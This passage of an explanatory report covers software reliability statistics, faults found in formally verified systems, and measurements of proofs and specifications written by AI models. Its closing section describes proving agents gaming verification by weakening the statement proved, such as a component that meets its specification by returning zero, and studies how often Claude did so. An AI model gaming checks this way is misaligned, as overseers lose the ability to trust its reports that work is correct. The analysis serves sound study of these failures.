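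0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.368) ≈ 0.96

The chance of failure on the next demand is now about 0.04 × 0.001, or 0.00004, down from 0.0001 before the run. An assessor who gave no weight to perfection and began with all failure probabilities equally likely would put the chance at about 0.001 after the same run. However, a single failure would reduce the belief in perfection to zero, and Littlewood and Rushby say the channel must then be replaced entirely.

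The weak point is the assumption that an imperfect system fails on exactly one demand in a thousand. If it failed on one in a billion, 1,000 successes would be almost no evidence of perfection. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues avoid this assumption in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (2015). The assessor states only a belief θ that the software is perfect and a probability x that its failure probability is above y. Zhao and colleagues then find the distribution that fits these statements and gives the lowest belief in perfection after n successes.

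In this least favourable case, the unspecified probability lies just above zero, where the software is imperfect but almost never fails. The probability x lies at y, the lowest value it can take. The belief in perfection after n successes is then:

θ / (1 − x + x × (1 − y)^n)

With θ at 0.9, x at 0.05 and y at 0.001, confidence that the software is perfect rises to only 0.93 after 1,000 demands without failure. It cannot exceed 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947, however long the system runs, because failure-free operation cannot distinguish perfection from a failure probability of almost zero.

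Zhao and colleagues call this result disappointing and look for distributions that a reasonable assessor would reject before seeing any test results. They argue that an assessor would rarely have grounds for attaching a lump of probability to one exact failure probability other than zero. As an illustration, they require a smooth curve with a single peak from a standard family, the beta distributions. These are the beliefs in perfection under each approach, all starting from 0.9:

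| Belief about imperfect software | After 1,000 demands | After 10,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on 1 demand in 1,000 | 0.961 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 |
| Least favourable distribution | 0.929 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| Smooth curve with one peak | 0.957 | 0.993 | 0.999 |

Zhao and colleagues admit that a regulator could reject the beta family as too restrictive.

The low values in the middle row are less worrying for safety than they look, because software that almost never fails is nearly as good as perfect software. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, look instead for the distribution that gives the worst prediction of future failures. They prove that this distribution puts all the probability of imperfection on a single failure probability. As in Salako and Muhammad's later method, that probability is low enough for the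 software to survive the run but high enough for it to fail afterwards.

For a starting belief of 0.9 and 1,000 successes, failure on the next demand is most likely if imperfect software has a failure probability very close to 0.001, the value in the simple example. The chance of failure on the next demand is then about 0.00004, and no other assumption about imperfect software would make it higher. This worst-case figure is therefore less sensitive to that assumption than the belief of 0.96, but it still depends on the starting belief. With a starting belief of 0.5, it is about 0.00028, seven times higher.

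The same method gives predictions over longer periods. With a starting probability of 0.9, a system that has survived 1,000 demands has at least a 97 percent chance of surviving the next 1,000 and at least a 93 percent chance of surviving the next 9,000. As the period grows, this guaranteed minimum falls back towards 90 percent.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) offers a possible explanation of how aircraft certification works in practice. About a thousand test flights cannot support a prediction for the 100 million or more flights that a successful aircraft type may make. But certifiers initially need confidence only in the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, that experience supports a prediction for the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on. The account is plausible,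 but it implies that early passengers fly when the evidence of safety is weaker than it will be for later ones.

### Whether the argument extends to large software

Rushby's budget applies only to small monitoring and backup programs. Bertolino and Strigini likewise thought a probability of perfection above 90 percent was plausible only in special cases. One is a very simple, intensively checked program, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold. Another is a claim limited to a particular dangerous behaviour that a formal proof excludes. They gave large products such as telephone exchanges and word processors a negligible chance of being free of defects.

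Flight-control software is large too, and its record is good. In the 2013 slides, Rushby offers two possible explanations. One is that following the aviation standard makes dangerous faults extremely unlikely. The other is that the standard reduces the probability of imperfection only to about 1 in 10,000, and the extensive testing of whole aircraft, for which developers claim no credit, ensures that imperfect software fails in fewer than one case in a thousand. Together these two figures would give the failure rate of about 1 in 10 million that he infers from several incidents. Rushby writes that he does not know which is true. The question is hard to settle from the record, because it reflects only the product of the two factors.

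A claim about the whole life of a fleet needs a less extreme number. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that a 99 percent probability of freedom from catastrophic faults might be enough for "not expected to occur", with operating experience limiting the risk from the 1 percent chance that such a fault exists. That is still a strong claim for a large program, but it is much weaker than claiming a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

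### Finding evidence for the starting belief

All these calculations need a prior probability that the software is perfect, which a proof alone does not provide. Bertolino and Strigini wanted statistics on how often similar formal methods had missed faults in similar problems. They saw no special difficulty in the inference, but nobody was collecting the data.

Strigini and Povyakalo add that even a long failure-free record cannot show for certain that an older product was perfect, because it may have had faults but never met the circumstances that would make it fail. They propose using "quasi-fault-freeness", a failure probability so close to zero that the difference has little practical effect. Long failure-free service can support that claim.

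Zhao's thesis developed this idea and built separate models for evidence from testing, the development process and formal proof. The models for proof include doubts about the prover and the formal specification. Zhao acknowledges some of the results are very conservative, but suggests they could warn regulators about claims that rest on looser reasoning. A related paper, *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system*, uses the operating experience of earlier, similar systems. In 2025, Salako and Muhammad were still using least favourable distributions to assess failure-free tests.

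Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini proposed two ways to find realistic numbers for aviation. Researchers could ask certifiers to estimate how many of 100 systems meeting a given group of objectives might ever fail because of a fault those objectives were meant to exclude. They could also count how many such systems had been in service without failing in that way. The certifiers' answers would be opinions, and the count could include imperfect systems that had not yet failed.

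## Experiments that searched for faults in verified software

Some of the best evidence about what formal methods miss comes from researchers who tried to make verified software fail.

### Sixteen faults in three distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers so that the service survives if one crashes. In IronFleet and Verdi, every server must carry out the same commands in the same order, and the servers agree on that order using the MultiPaxos and Raft protocols, respectively. Chapar gives a weaker guarantee, causal consistency, under which anyone who can see the effect of an update can also see the update. The developers had written machine-checked proofs in Dafny for IronFleet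 and in Rocq, then called Coq, for the other two.

Fonseca and colleagues read the code and specifications, looking for assumptions that might be false, and tested those assumptions on running servers. One of their tools imitated a misbehaving network and disk by duplicating messages, interrupting writes and returning spurious errors. They also checked the verified systems for faults known from unverified ones, and searched specifically for errors in the protocols. The work took more than eight months.

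The study found 16 faults. Eleven were in the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network, the disk and the operating system, and nine of those could crash or hang a server. Three were in the verification tools, two were in specifications, and none were in the protocols.

One specification fault concerned repeated requests. A client that gets no reply sends its request again, and the server has to recognise the duplicate, or a request to add 1 to a counter would add 2. IronFleet's code did this correctly, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the check off, the program still passed verification. The proof therefore does not ensure that the server detects duplicates. They also proved from the specification that a single counter operation could leave the counter at any value. The developers agreed that the specification did not cover duplicates, but said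 that they already knew this and had not promised that it would.

IronFleet also had a fault in its build program, NuBuild, which ran Dafny on each file and read the output. If the underlying prover crashed, Dafny printed its usual summary with no errors, followed by a message that the prover had crashed. NuBuild stopped reading after the summary, so after a crash it reported success for any program, even one that asserted "false", and built it. The IronFleet package supplied a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which caused this kind of crash.

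Chapar's shim layer had a fault because Chapar's algorithm relies on a network that delivers each message once, but its servers used UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. In one test, a client set "key" to "NA" and then to "Request". A second client read "Request" and stored "Reply" under "key-effect". The network then delivered the first message again, and a server applied it, which set "key" back to "NA". A third client could now read "Reply" but not the request that had prompted it, which causal consistency forbids.

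Another of the 11 faults was in code that Coq had generated from a verified function in Verdi. The function lists the log entries that a recovering server has missed, and it calls itself once for each entry. When a server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the nested calls used up the memory available for them and crashed the server that was helping it recover. The function returns the right list in the model, where memory never runs out.

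For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of fault reports from four unverified systems and found that 12 of the 555 faults were protocol faults. They decline to compare the totals, because the unverified systems have far more features and users. Their explanation for the absence of protocol faults in the verified systems is that a verified component can break a proved property only if the code contains a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, happens to hide it.

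A proof that a protocol is correct does not rule out faults in the programs that implement it. Lim, writing for the testing company Antithesis in 2026, reports that its engineers found faults in every Raft implementation they tested, although Raft has a machine-checked proof. The protocol assumes that each server handles one event at a time. HashiCorp's widely used implementation breaks this assumption with a shortcut that lets one thread handle certain incoming messages while the main thread does other work, so two servers could win the same election. Verdi had no such fault, but it does not use multiple threads, so its simplicity may explain part of its advantage.

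### Random programs for C compilers

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, used a program called Csmith to generate random C programs, each with only one correct result. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the translations and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, the compiler behind it was probably at fault. This method would miss a mistake that most of the compilers shared, and Knight and Leveson's programs often did share mistakes. However, Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

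Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 faults to 11 development teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without reporting an error.

One of the 11 was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the C program should. Yang and colleagues found six faults that made it generate wrong code, all in the unverified front end, which reads the program text. The first involved this expression:

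```
-1 <= (1 && x)
```

The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the result should be 1, but CompCert generated code that returned 0. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover conversions between number types, where the error had occurred.

Two more faults came from the model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has a 16-bit field for a distance in memory, with a minimum of −32,768, but CompCert produced the instruction with a value of −44,432. The model omitted this limit, so the proof was valid for the model but did not rule out the error on a real processor. In this case, the assembler, which turns the instructions into machine code, rejected the invalid instruction.

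Yang and colleagues found no faults in the verified optimising passes in the middle of CompCert, although they had found faults in the same part of every other compiler they tested. They used about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and by early 2011 they could no longer make its development version generate wrong code.

John Regehr, one of the team, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1, and found no wrong code from either. CompCert's creator, Xavier Leroy, replied that Csmith had been a great help with the new version because it had exposed several missing cases that made the compiler stop with an internal error. Such errors don't contradict the theorem, which covers only programs that CompCert compiles successfully.

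People have since found further faults that do produce wrong code. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, describe a memory-copying operation that CompCert mistranslated without warning on four types of processor, and a rarely used multiply-and-add instruction whose arguments it printed in the wrong order. They also list wrong statements about which registers certain instructions overwrite. These errors seem to have done no harm, but because of them a developer could have added a new optimisation, proved it correct and still got faulty machine code. None of the problems they found was in the verified parts of CompCert.

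### Cryptographic libraries

In 2026 there was a dispute over libcrux, a partly verified library from the company Cryspen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents 13 faults in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging service Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs.

Kobeissi's firm works through three of the four in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026). One is in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys that should resist quantum computers. ML-KEM compresses numbers to d bits, and the standard restores a compressed number y as follows, rounding down:

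(3329 × y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d

Adding half the divisor before dividing rounds the result to the nearest whole number. The specification instead added 1664, the right constant for compression, where the divisor is 3329. For y = 0 and d = 1, the specification gives 832 and the standard gives 0.

The program itself used the right constant, so a proof that it met this specification should have failed. But the project's build settings made the proof checker accept the relevant module without checking it. The checker also accepted a false lemma without checking it. Under that lemma, certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit in one bit. The build skipped slow proofs by default, while the documentation listed the module as fully verified. In another post, Symbolic Software (2026) reports a false assumption about processor instructions in the library's digital-signature code,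 which made the proofs that relied on it unsound.

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, had written in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that nobody had yet found a fault in libcrux's verified code. The three ML-KEM cases don't strictly refute this, because the running code was right each time. A developer known as bshastry also reports about 10 million test runs that compared libcrux's ML-KEM with other implementations and found no differences. However, readers would expect "verified" to mean that the checker had checked the proof. Symbolic Software sells security services and was in an open quarrel with Cryspen, but the code and build settings it quotes are public.

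Bhargavan also describes the record of an older verified library, HACL*, which Firefox and Linux use. It has about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified sources and 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications and had to change the code and proofs. More often, users reported faults in the unverified C, which makes up little more than 1 percent of the total.

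### Lean programs and the tools behind proofs

According to the makers of Lean (2026), a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the code correct. The main theorem states that compressing any data up to a size limit and then decompressing it returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes removing the theorems and documentation, so that the code would not look verified, and having a Claude agent attack it. The agent ran the program on about 105 million inputs over about 19 hours.

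The experiment found no memory errors in the verified code, but a 156-byte file exposed two faults elsewhere. The file's header gave the size of its compressed data as 2^64 − 1 bytes. The first fault was in the code that reads archives, which had no proofs. It requested that much memory without checking the stated size against the file's real size. With a slightly smaller stated size, the program would run out of memory and crash. The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. The runtime added 24 bytes for its own records, which made the total too large for a 64-bit number, so it wrapped round to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes, and the program could write past the end of them.

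The theorem would not have covered this file even if the proof had included the archive code, because the theorem applies only to data that the program itself compressed. An attacker can send a file made in some other way.

Faults in a proof tool can also cause it to accept false theorems. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a mismatch in Lean between the logical definition of a text operation and the compiled code for it. For a request for one byte at an enormous position in a text, the definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Lean can accept the result of compiled code as a step in a proof, so the researchers could derive a contradiction and, from it, any theorem. Lean's core checker was not at fault, and a list of the proof's assumptions would have shown that the proof relied on the compiler. The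 Lean team fixed the fault within five days.

Faults in verification tools are not unusual. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that random testing led developers to fix 50 faults in Frama-C, a verification tool for C, and exposed others in Dafny and in commercial tools for checking chip designs. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an estimate of one critical fault a year in Coq, but think it very unlikely that anyone would rely on one by accident and not notice. Specifications may need more attention than provers. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents building verified checkers. Reviewers found defects in the specifications after machines had checked the code and the proofs, and some of these defects were in published standards.

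### Proving a library that people had already tested

*Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign to verify parts of the Rust programming language's standard library, which had already been heavily tested. Rust prevents many memory errors automatically, but the library contains thousands of functions marked "unsafe", in which the programmer must prevent some of those errors. The campaign began in November 2024 and offers rewards to outside contributors. Its main aim is to prove the absence of undefined behaviour, such as reading past the end of an array.

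The library has 33,955 functions. A tool generated proof attempts for 16,748 of them by calling each function on every possible input. It skipped the rest, mostly because they work with types of data that are not fixed in advance. The proof succeeded for 11,970 functions, about 35 percent of the library. Only 989 functions, about 3 percent, have a proof against a written contract stating what the function requires and guarantees. Without a contract, a successful proof shows only that the function avoids the kinds of error the tool checks for, not that it returns the right answer. The tool does not check for every kind of undefined behaviour.

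Cook and colleagues found no new memory-safety faults, but they did find documentation errors, including missing "unsafe" labels, incorrect comments about what makes code safe, and wrong descriptions of when a function stops with an error. Programmers rely on this documentation when they write unsafe code, so the errors could have caused faults elsewhere. They also found two faults in the campaign by randomly testing vector instructions, which process several numbers at once, rather than by proof.

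Cook and colleagues credit the library's existing tests for the absence of new memory faults. The result may also reflect which functions the tools could handle, since the remaining faults may be in the parts that are hardest to prove. Of the 11,970 successes, 10,194 were ordinary functions with no unsafe code of their own, and nobody has yet completed the two challenges on concurrent code.

### Fault counts, failure rates and effort

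The number of faults found in software can be a poor guide to how often it fails. Yang and colleagues reported more than twice as many faults in LLVM as in GCC. Yet when they compiled a million random programs, the newest LLVM version they tested mistranslated about 2 of them and the newest GCC version about 54. The two measures can differ because the counts include faults that developers had since fixed, which no longer affect the failure rate. The rates also depend on the test programs, and Yang and colleagues note that they could make a compiler's crash rate as high as they liked by generating code that triggers known faults.

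Regehr ran a million tests on CompCert without a failure. By the formula for failure-free tests, this gives 95 percent confidence that CompCert mistranslates fewer than about 3 in a million programs like those Csmith generates. But GCC and Clang, LLVM's C compiler, did almost as well with their optimisers switched off. GCC made one error and Clang made none, so the tests can't show that CompCert is more reliable than they are in that mode. Regehr's argument for CompCert is that it produces better code than they do in that mode, and that with their optimisers on they would mistranslate a few programs in a million.

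The studies also provide some evidence about the probability of imperfection. Two of Fonseca and colleagues' three systems could fail in operation, so an assessor should not give a whole system much credit just because its core has a proof. The evidence about the verified protocols is much more favourable, but it comes from only three systems.

None of these studies gave two teams equal budgets to build the same program, one using proof and the other using tests and reviews. *Keel* (2026) does put a verified and an unverified program through the same attack. Both programs check certificates, which are proofs that a small program is safe to run inside the Linux kernel. Keel never crashed, hung or misused memory on about 64 million altered certificates. The same inputs exposed at least five faults in the unverified checker, and a 180-byte certificate made it follow an invalid memory address.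 Keel's developers ran the comparison, and it does not show how the unverified checker would have performed if its developers had spent as much effort on testing as Keel's developers spent on the proof.

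## Measurements of proofs and specifications written by AI

During 2026, language models began to write proofs about ordinary software and mathematics faster than any team of people could. Kleppmann (2025) expected this in *Prediction*, arguing that proofs suit language models unusually well because it doesn't matter if a model produces nonsense. The proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model tries again.

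The largest example is a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems, but nobody has to read them to know what Claude proved, because the theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had agreed on that statement of the theorem for centuries.

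Software rarely comes with a formal specification, so someone has to write one, and increasingly a model does. A proof checker rejects invalid proofs, but it will accept a valid proof even if the specification doesn't describe what the software should do.

### 123 libraries and 180 million lines of proof

Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source libraries by fuzzing, or running them on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to some of the library's functions. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that turned such tests into proofs. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points in 123 libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*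 (2026).

The researchers took the expected outcome of each fuzz test and expressed it as a property of the compiled program, in machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's core checked them. In words, the theorem for each entry point is:

*For every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program, running on the modelled processor and operating system, exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.*

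OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof, and about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Reading all 180 million lines at one line a second, without stopping, would take nearly six years.

Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of faults that fuzzing had missed, including logic errors and a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. For users of the libraries, these faults are the project's most solid result, because a developer can confirm each one in the real code without trusting the model or the proof. Where Claude changed a program, the theorem covers only the repaired version. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for entry points that needed no changes, along with the specifications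 for those it could not prove. The unproved specifications are useful because a list of successes would not show how often the method fails.

The theorem leaves out a good deal:

- It does not cover wrong results, unless the fuzz test happens to check for them. An image library that turned every picture into a black square could satisfy it.
- It does not cover functions that no entry point reaches, or other ways of calling the functions that one does reach.
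- It says nothing about inputs of 64 MB or more, or about a machine with less memory than the model's fixed budget.
- The model has a single thread and a self-contained program file, so it omits interference between threads and libraries that a program loads when it starts.
- Real hardware can misbehave, and the real Linux may differ from the modelled one.
- A version of the same library compiled for another processor is a different program.

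The last of these affects most users immediately, because, as Anthropic acknowledges, "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM". In the terms used for the tank, one of the assumptions is false for them, so the bound on the probability of harm is 1 until someone supplies a further argument. Such an argument is not hard to imagine, because both versions come from the same source code and a memory error in the source would usually show up in both. But it would be an argument about compilers and system libraries, and the 180 million lines don't contain it.

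Two smaller results from the same project cover more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of how CPython, the usual implementation, behaves. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both the interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases, and the roughly 850 disagreements were known edge cases.

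### Machine code for PCs and phones

A week after Anthropic's announcement, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 released a proof for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains why this is harder. Programs on ordinary Linux systems use a library called glibc, which does a lot of work before the program itself starts and picks different machine code for different processors. The version of its text-comparison routine chosen for the test machine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, compared with 14 instructions and 4 jumps for the equivalent routine in the simpler library that Anthropic used.

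The x86 theorem covers a whole run of one program, from when Linux starts it until it exits, and specifies how every run that reaches the main part of the program must end. It allows a run to crash or get stuck during start-up, which a reader might not expect from the phrase "end to end", but it limits what the program can do before then. The theorem assumes one specific processor, a kernel that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference. Leip presents the release as a research preview, and the project was only about six weeks old.

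In November, Google DeepMind proved much richer security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol behind Signal, a messaging service that people use on their phones (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). The proofs cover unmodified machine code for AArch64, the 64-bit version of ARM. The properties include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes private again some time after a theft.

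The AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, whose meaning depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. Reviewing those 26,000 lines carefully would take a long time, but a team of experts could realistically do it. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the agents that wrote the proofs could not change the specifications.

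### Accepted programs that promise nothing

The specifications for the libraries and Signal came from existing tests or were approved by people. Many experiments in AI-written software use neither check, and they often report only the share of programs that the verifier accepted. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured what that share can leave out.

They illustrate the problem with the task of returning the largest number in a list. Dafny accepts a program like this one:

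```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, m: int) {
  m in nums && forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= m
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int) {
  m := 0;
}
```

MaxCorrect states the requirement correctly, but the method doesn't refer to it. A Dafny method's guarantees go in "ensures" clauses, and this method has none. Dafny therefore checks little more than that the method finishes and performs no illegal operations, so a method body that always returns 0 would pass.

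Adding the missing clause doesn't help if the predicate is too weak:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, m: int) {
  m >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, m)
{
  m := 0;
}
```

The method now has a named specification, MaxCorrect, and Dafny proves that the method satisfies it. But MaxCorrect accepts any nonnegative number, so the method can return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

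To see how often proofs lack a tie to a specification, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a published system by Li and colleagues, in which a language model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three collections of programming exercises. The last two columns give percentages of the programs that Dafny accepted:

| Exercises | Attempts | Accepted by Dafny | Any "ensures" clause | Tied to a separate specification |
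|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | about 11% | 2.3% |

The 1.9 percent figure, far below the 99.1 percent, comes from a check on syntax. To count as tied, a method needs an "ensures" clause that mentions the name of a predicate or function from the specification file. Vempaty and colleagues warn that this does not measure meaning. A method whose clause directly states that its result is twice its input fails the check, though that is a good specification. A clause that uses a named predicate passes even if the predicate is true of everything. So 1.9 percent is not the share of meaningful proofs. The middle column is better evidence, because it shows that nearly 95 percent of the accepted HumanEval programs had no clause specifying anything about their results.

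The experiment copied the prompt that Li and colleagues published, which contains an example with no "ensures" clause. The example has test cases instead, which Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks only when the program runs. Claude followed this example, so the figures do not show that it tends to write empty proofs. The programs themselves were mostly fine, and about 93 percent of the HumanEval attempts passed that benchmark's ordinary tests. But the proofs added very little to what the tests had already shown, which a reader could not tell from the figure "99.1 percent verified" alone.

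Vempaty and colleagues also measured their own system, VCG, which rejects any component that is not tied to its specification. On two collections of Rust exercises, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5 percent) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8 percent) still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications probably explain some of these failures. Others could come from the translation into Rust, the code that connects the program to the tests, or mistakes in the tests. The totals do not show how many failures came from each cause.

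Post2Exe tests specifications more directly by turning each one into a runnable program and trying it on right and wrong answers. In the larger collection, 1,316 programs were fully verified and passed every hidden test, but only 535 of them also passed Post2Exe and the benchmark's other requirements, including one on preconditions. A program can therefore give the right answers and have a valid proof even though its specification fails to describe the task.

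### Translations that change the meaning

A specification can also go wrong when a model translates it from ordinary mathematics or from existing code. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, take an example from FaithformBench, a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues (2026). It starts from a deliberate mistake: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. Adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9, so the right answer is 45. A faithful translation would keep the mistake, and any attempt to prove it would fail. Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, wrote this:

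```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ makes x a natural number, so the possible powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and none of them is 5. The assumption h can therefore never be true, which makes the false conclusion provable, as with the tank's contradictory sensor readings. If x were a real number, a value of about 1.465 would satisfy h, and the false conclusion would be unprovable.

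Cornish and colleagues found silent corrections of this kind in every specially trained translator they tested. The problem was worst in the models that were best at translating correct statements. One possible reason is that training on true statements biases these models towards producing something provable. Such corrections are a problem in software verification, where a proof attempt is most useful when it fails because the program is wrong.

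Compiling is also weak evidence that a translation is faithful. Tolmach and Klaus cite another study in which 89.5 percent of an agent's translations of graduate-level statements into Lean compiled, but only 60.5 percent were faithful.

SysMoBench tests whether AI models can describe real distributed systems in TLA+, a language for modelling a system as states and steps. Tolmach and Klaus report that leading models' descriptions scored close to 100 percent on syntax but about 46 percent on conformance to the actual code. Asked to describe Etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol, Claude returned more or less the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Such a specification is little help in finding faults like those Antithesis found in Raft implementations, which arose where the programs departed from the protocol.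 In another case, a model's description of ZooKeeper, a similar system, kept servers' old votes in a set, while the real code replaces a server's old vote with its new one.

An unfaithful model can still be useful for finding faults. Tolmach and Klaus mention that Boris Cherny, who leads the programming tool Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a software kit and obtained 16 proposed fixes from a couple of short prompts. When a formal model predicts a fault, a developer can look for it in the running program, as Dubray did with the payment system. When the model predicts no fault, the developer has nothing specific to look for, so errors in the model are more likely to go unnoticed. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in saying that people are still necessary, but the benchmark results support that claim.

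### Formal specifications for 500 real repairs

Results differ when the specification is good. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) started from 500 real issues reported in open-source Python projects, each with a repair written by a person and a set of hidden tests. An AI pipeline added a formal specification, a program in a language that a verifier can handle, and a proof that the program meets the specification. The pipeline makes assumptions about functions that the repair calls but does not change, and tests these assumptions by running the real functions on many inputs.

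In one of the issues, a plotting program cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the plot's edges from a simplified set of points. The specification requires the plot's bounding box to contain every point and each side of the box to touch at least one. Without the second requirement, an enormous box would have satisfied the specification.

Claude Opus 4.8, working without specifications, produced repairs that passed all the hidden tests for 425 of the 500 issues (85.0 percent). AI auditors then searched for inputs on which each of these repairs gave a different result from the human one, and repairs for only 58.2 percent of the issues survived. The audit therefore overturned 134 repairs. Ma and colleagues describe these as 26.8 percent of the repairs that passed the tests, but that is their share of all 500 issues. They are nearly 32 percent of the 425 repairs that passed. Some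 may have been acceptable, since an issue can leave a detail open and a repair that settles it differently from the human one counts as overturned.

Claude did much better when it received a correct specification:

| What Claude received | Passed hidden tests | Passed the stricter check too |
|---|---|---|
| The issue alone | 85.0% | 58.2% |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% | 80.0% |
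| A correct formal specification, average of three tools | 95.1% | 94.2% |

With a formal specification, almost every repair that passed the tests also passed the stricter check. Ma and colleagues conclude that formal specifications close the gap that tests leave. However, the 94.2 and 80.0 percent figures are not directly comparable, because they come from different checks. In the first two rows, auditors looked for differences from the human repair. In the third, a verifier had to prove the code correct against the specification, and a majority of three AI judges had to agree that the submitted repair matched the verified code. A proof is the harder test in that it covers inputs an auditor would never try, but it cannot detect differences that the specification allows, as an auditor can. The result is still good evidence that correct formal specifications help.

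The benefit disappeared when Claude wrote the specification itself. Its success rate on the hidden tests was between 83.8 and 85.6 percent, depending on the tool, compared with 85.0 percent without a specification. Nearly all of these repairs also passed verification against Claude's own specifications, so difficulty with the proofs does not explain the lost benefit.

Ma and colleagues therefore tested specification writing separately. AI auditors judged whether each specification excluded valid inputs, rejected correct code, accepted faulty code, made false assumptions about existing functions, or left out anything the issue required. Only 56 percent passed every check. Most failures involved incomplete coverage, which affected 42.5 percent of all specifications. If fixing an issue requires changes to three functions and the specification describes only one, a program can satisfy the specification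 without fixing the issue.

When Claude had failed to resolve an issue, 92 percent of its specifications failed the audit, and even when it had succeeded, 51 percent did. Bad specifications did not necessarily cause the bad repairs, since hard issues could produce both.

### The temptation to weaken the statement

An agent whose proof fails can correct the program, look for a better proof, or change the statement being proved, which is often the easiest option. The agent can weaken the statement by dropping a guarantee, excluding awkward inputs, or assuming the fact it could not prove. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to do this instead of finding the fault. For example, an early draft of VCG produced a component whose specification required only a result of at least zero, which the component met by returning zero.

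It is less clear how often models loosen specifications to make them easier to prove. If Claude had been doing this, Ma and colleagues should have seen many specifications that excluded valid inputs or accepted faulty code. They found the first defect in only about 3 percent of cases and the second in about 4 percent. Omissions were far more common, but leaving out a difficult function also makes a proof easier, so the figures don't show whether the agent overlooked the function or avoided it.

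The surest remedy is to settle the statement before the proof begins and prevent the prover from changing it to make the proof easier. Chaudhuri and colleagues did this with approved specifications, and the OSS-Fuzz work did something similar by starting from existing tests. Errors or gaps in those specifications or tests can still carry over into the statement.

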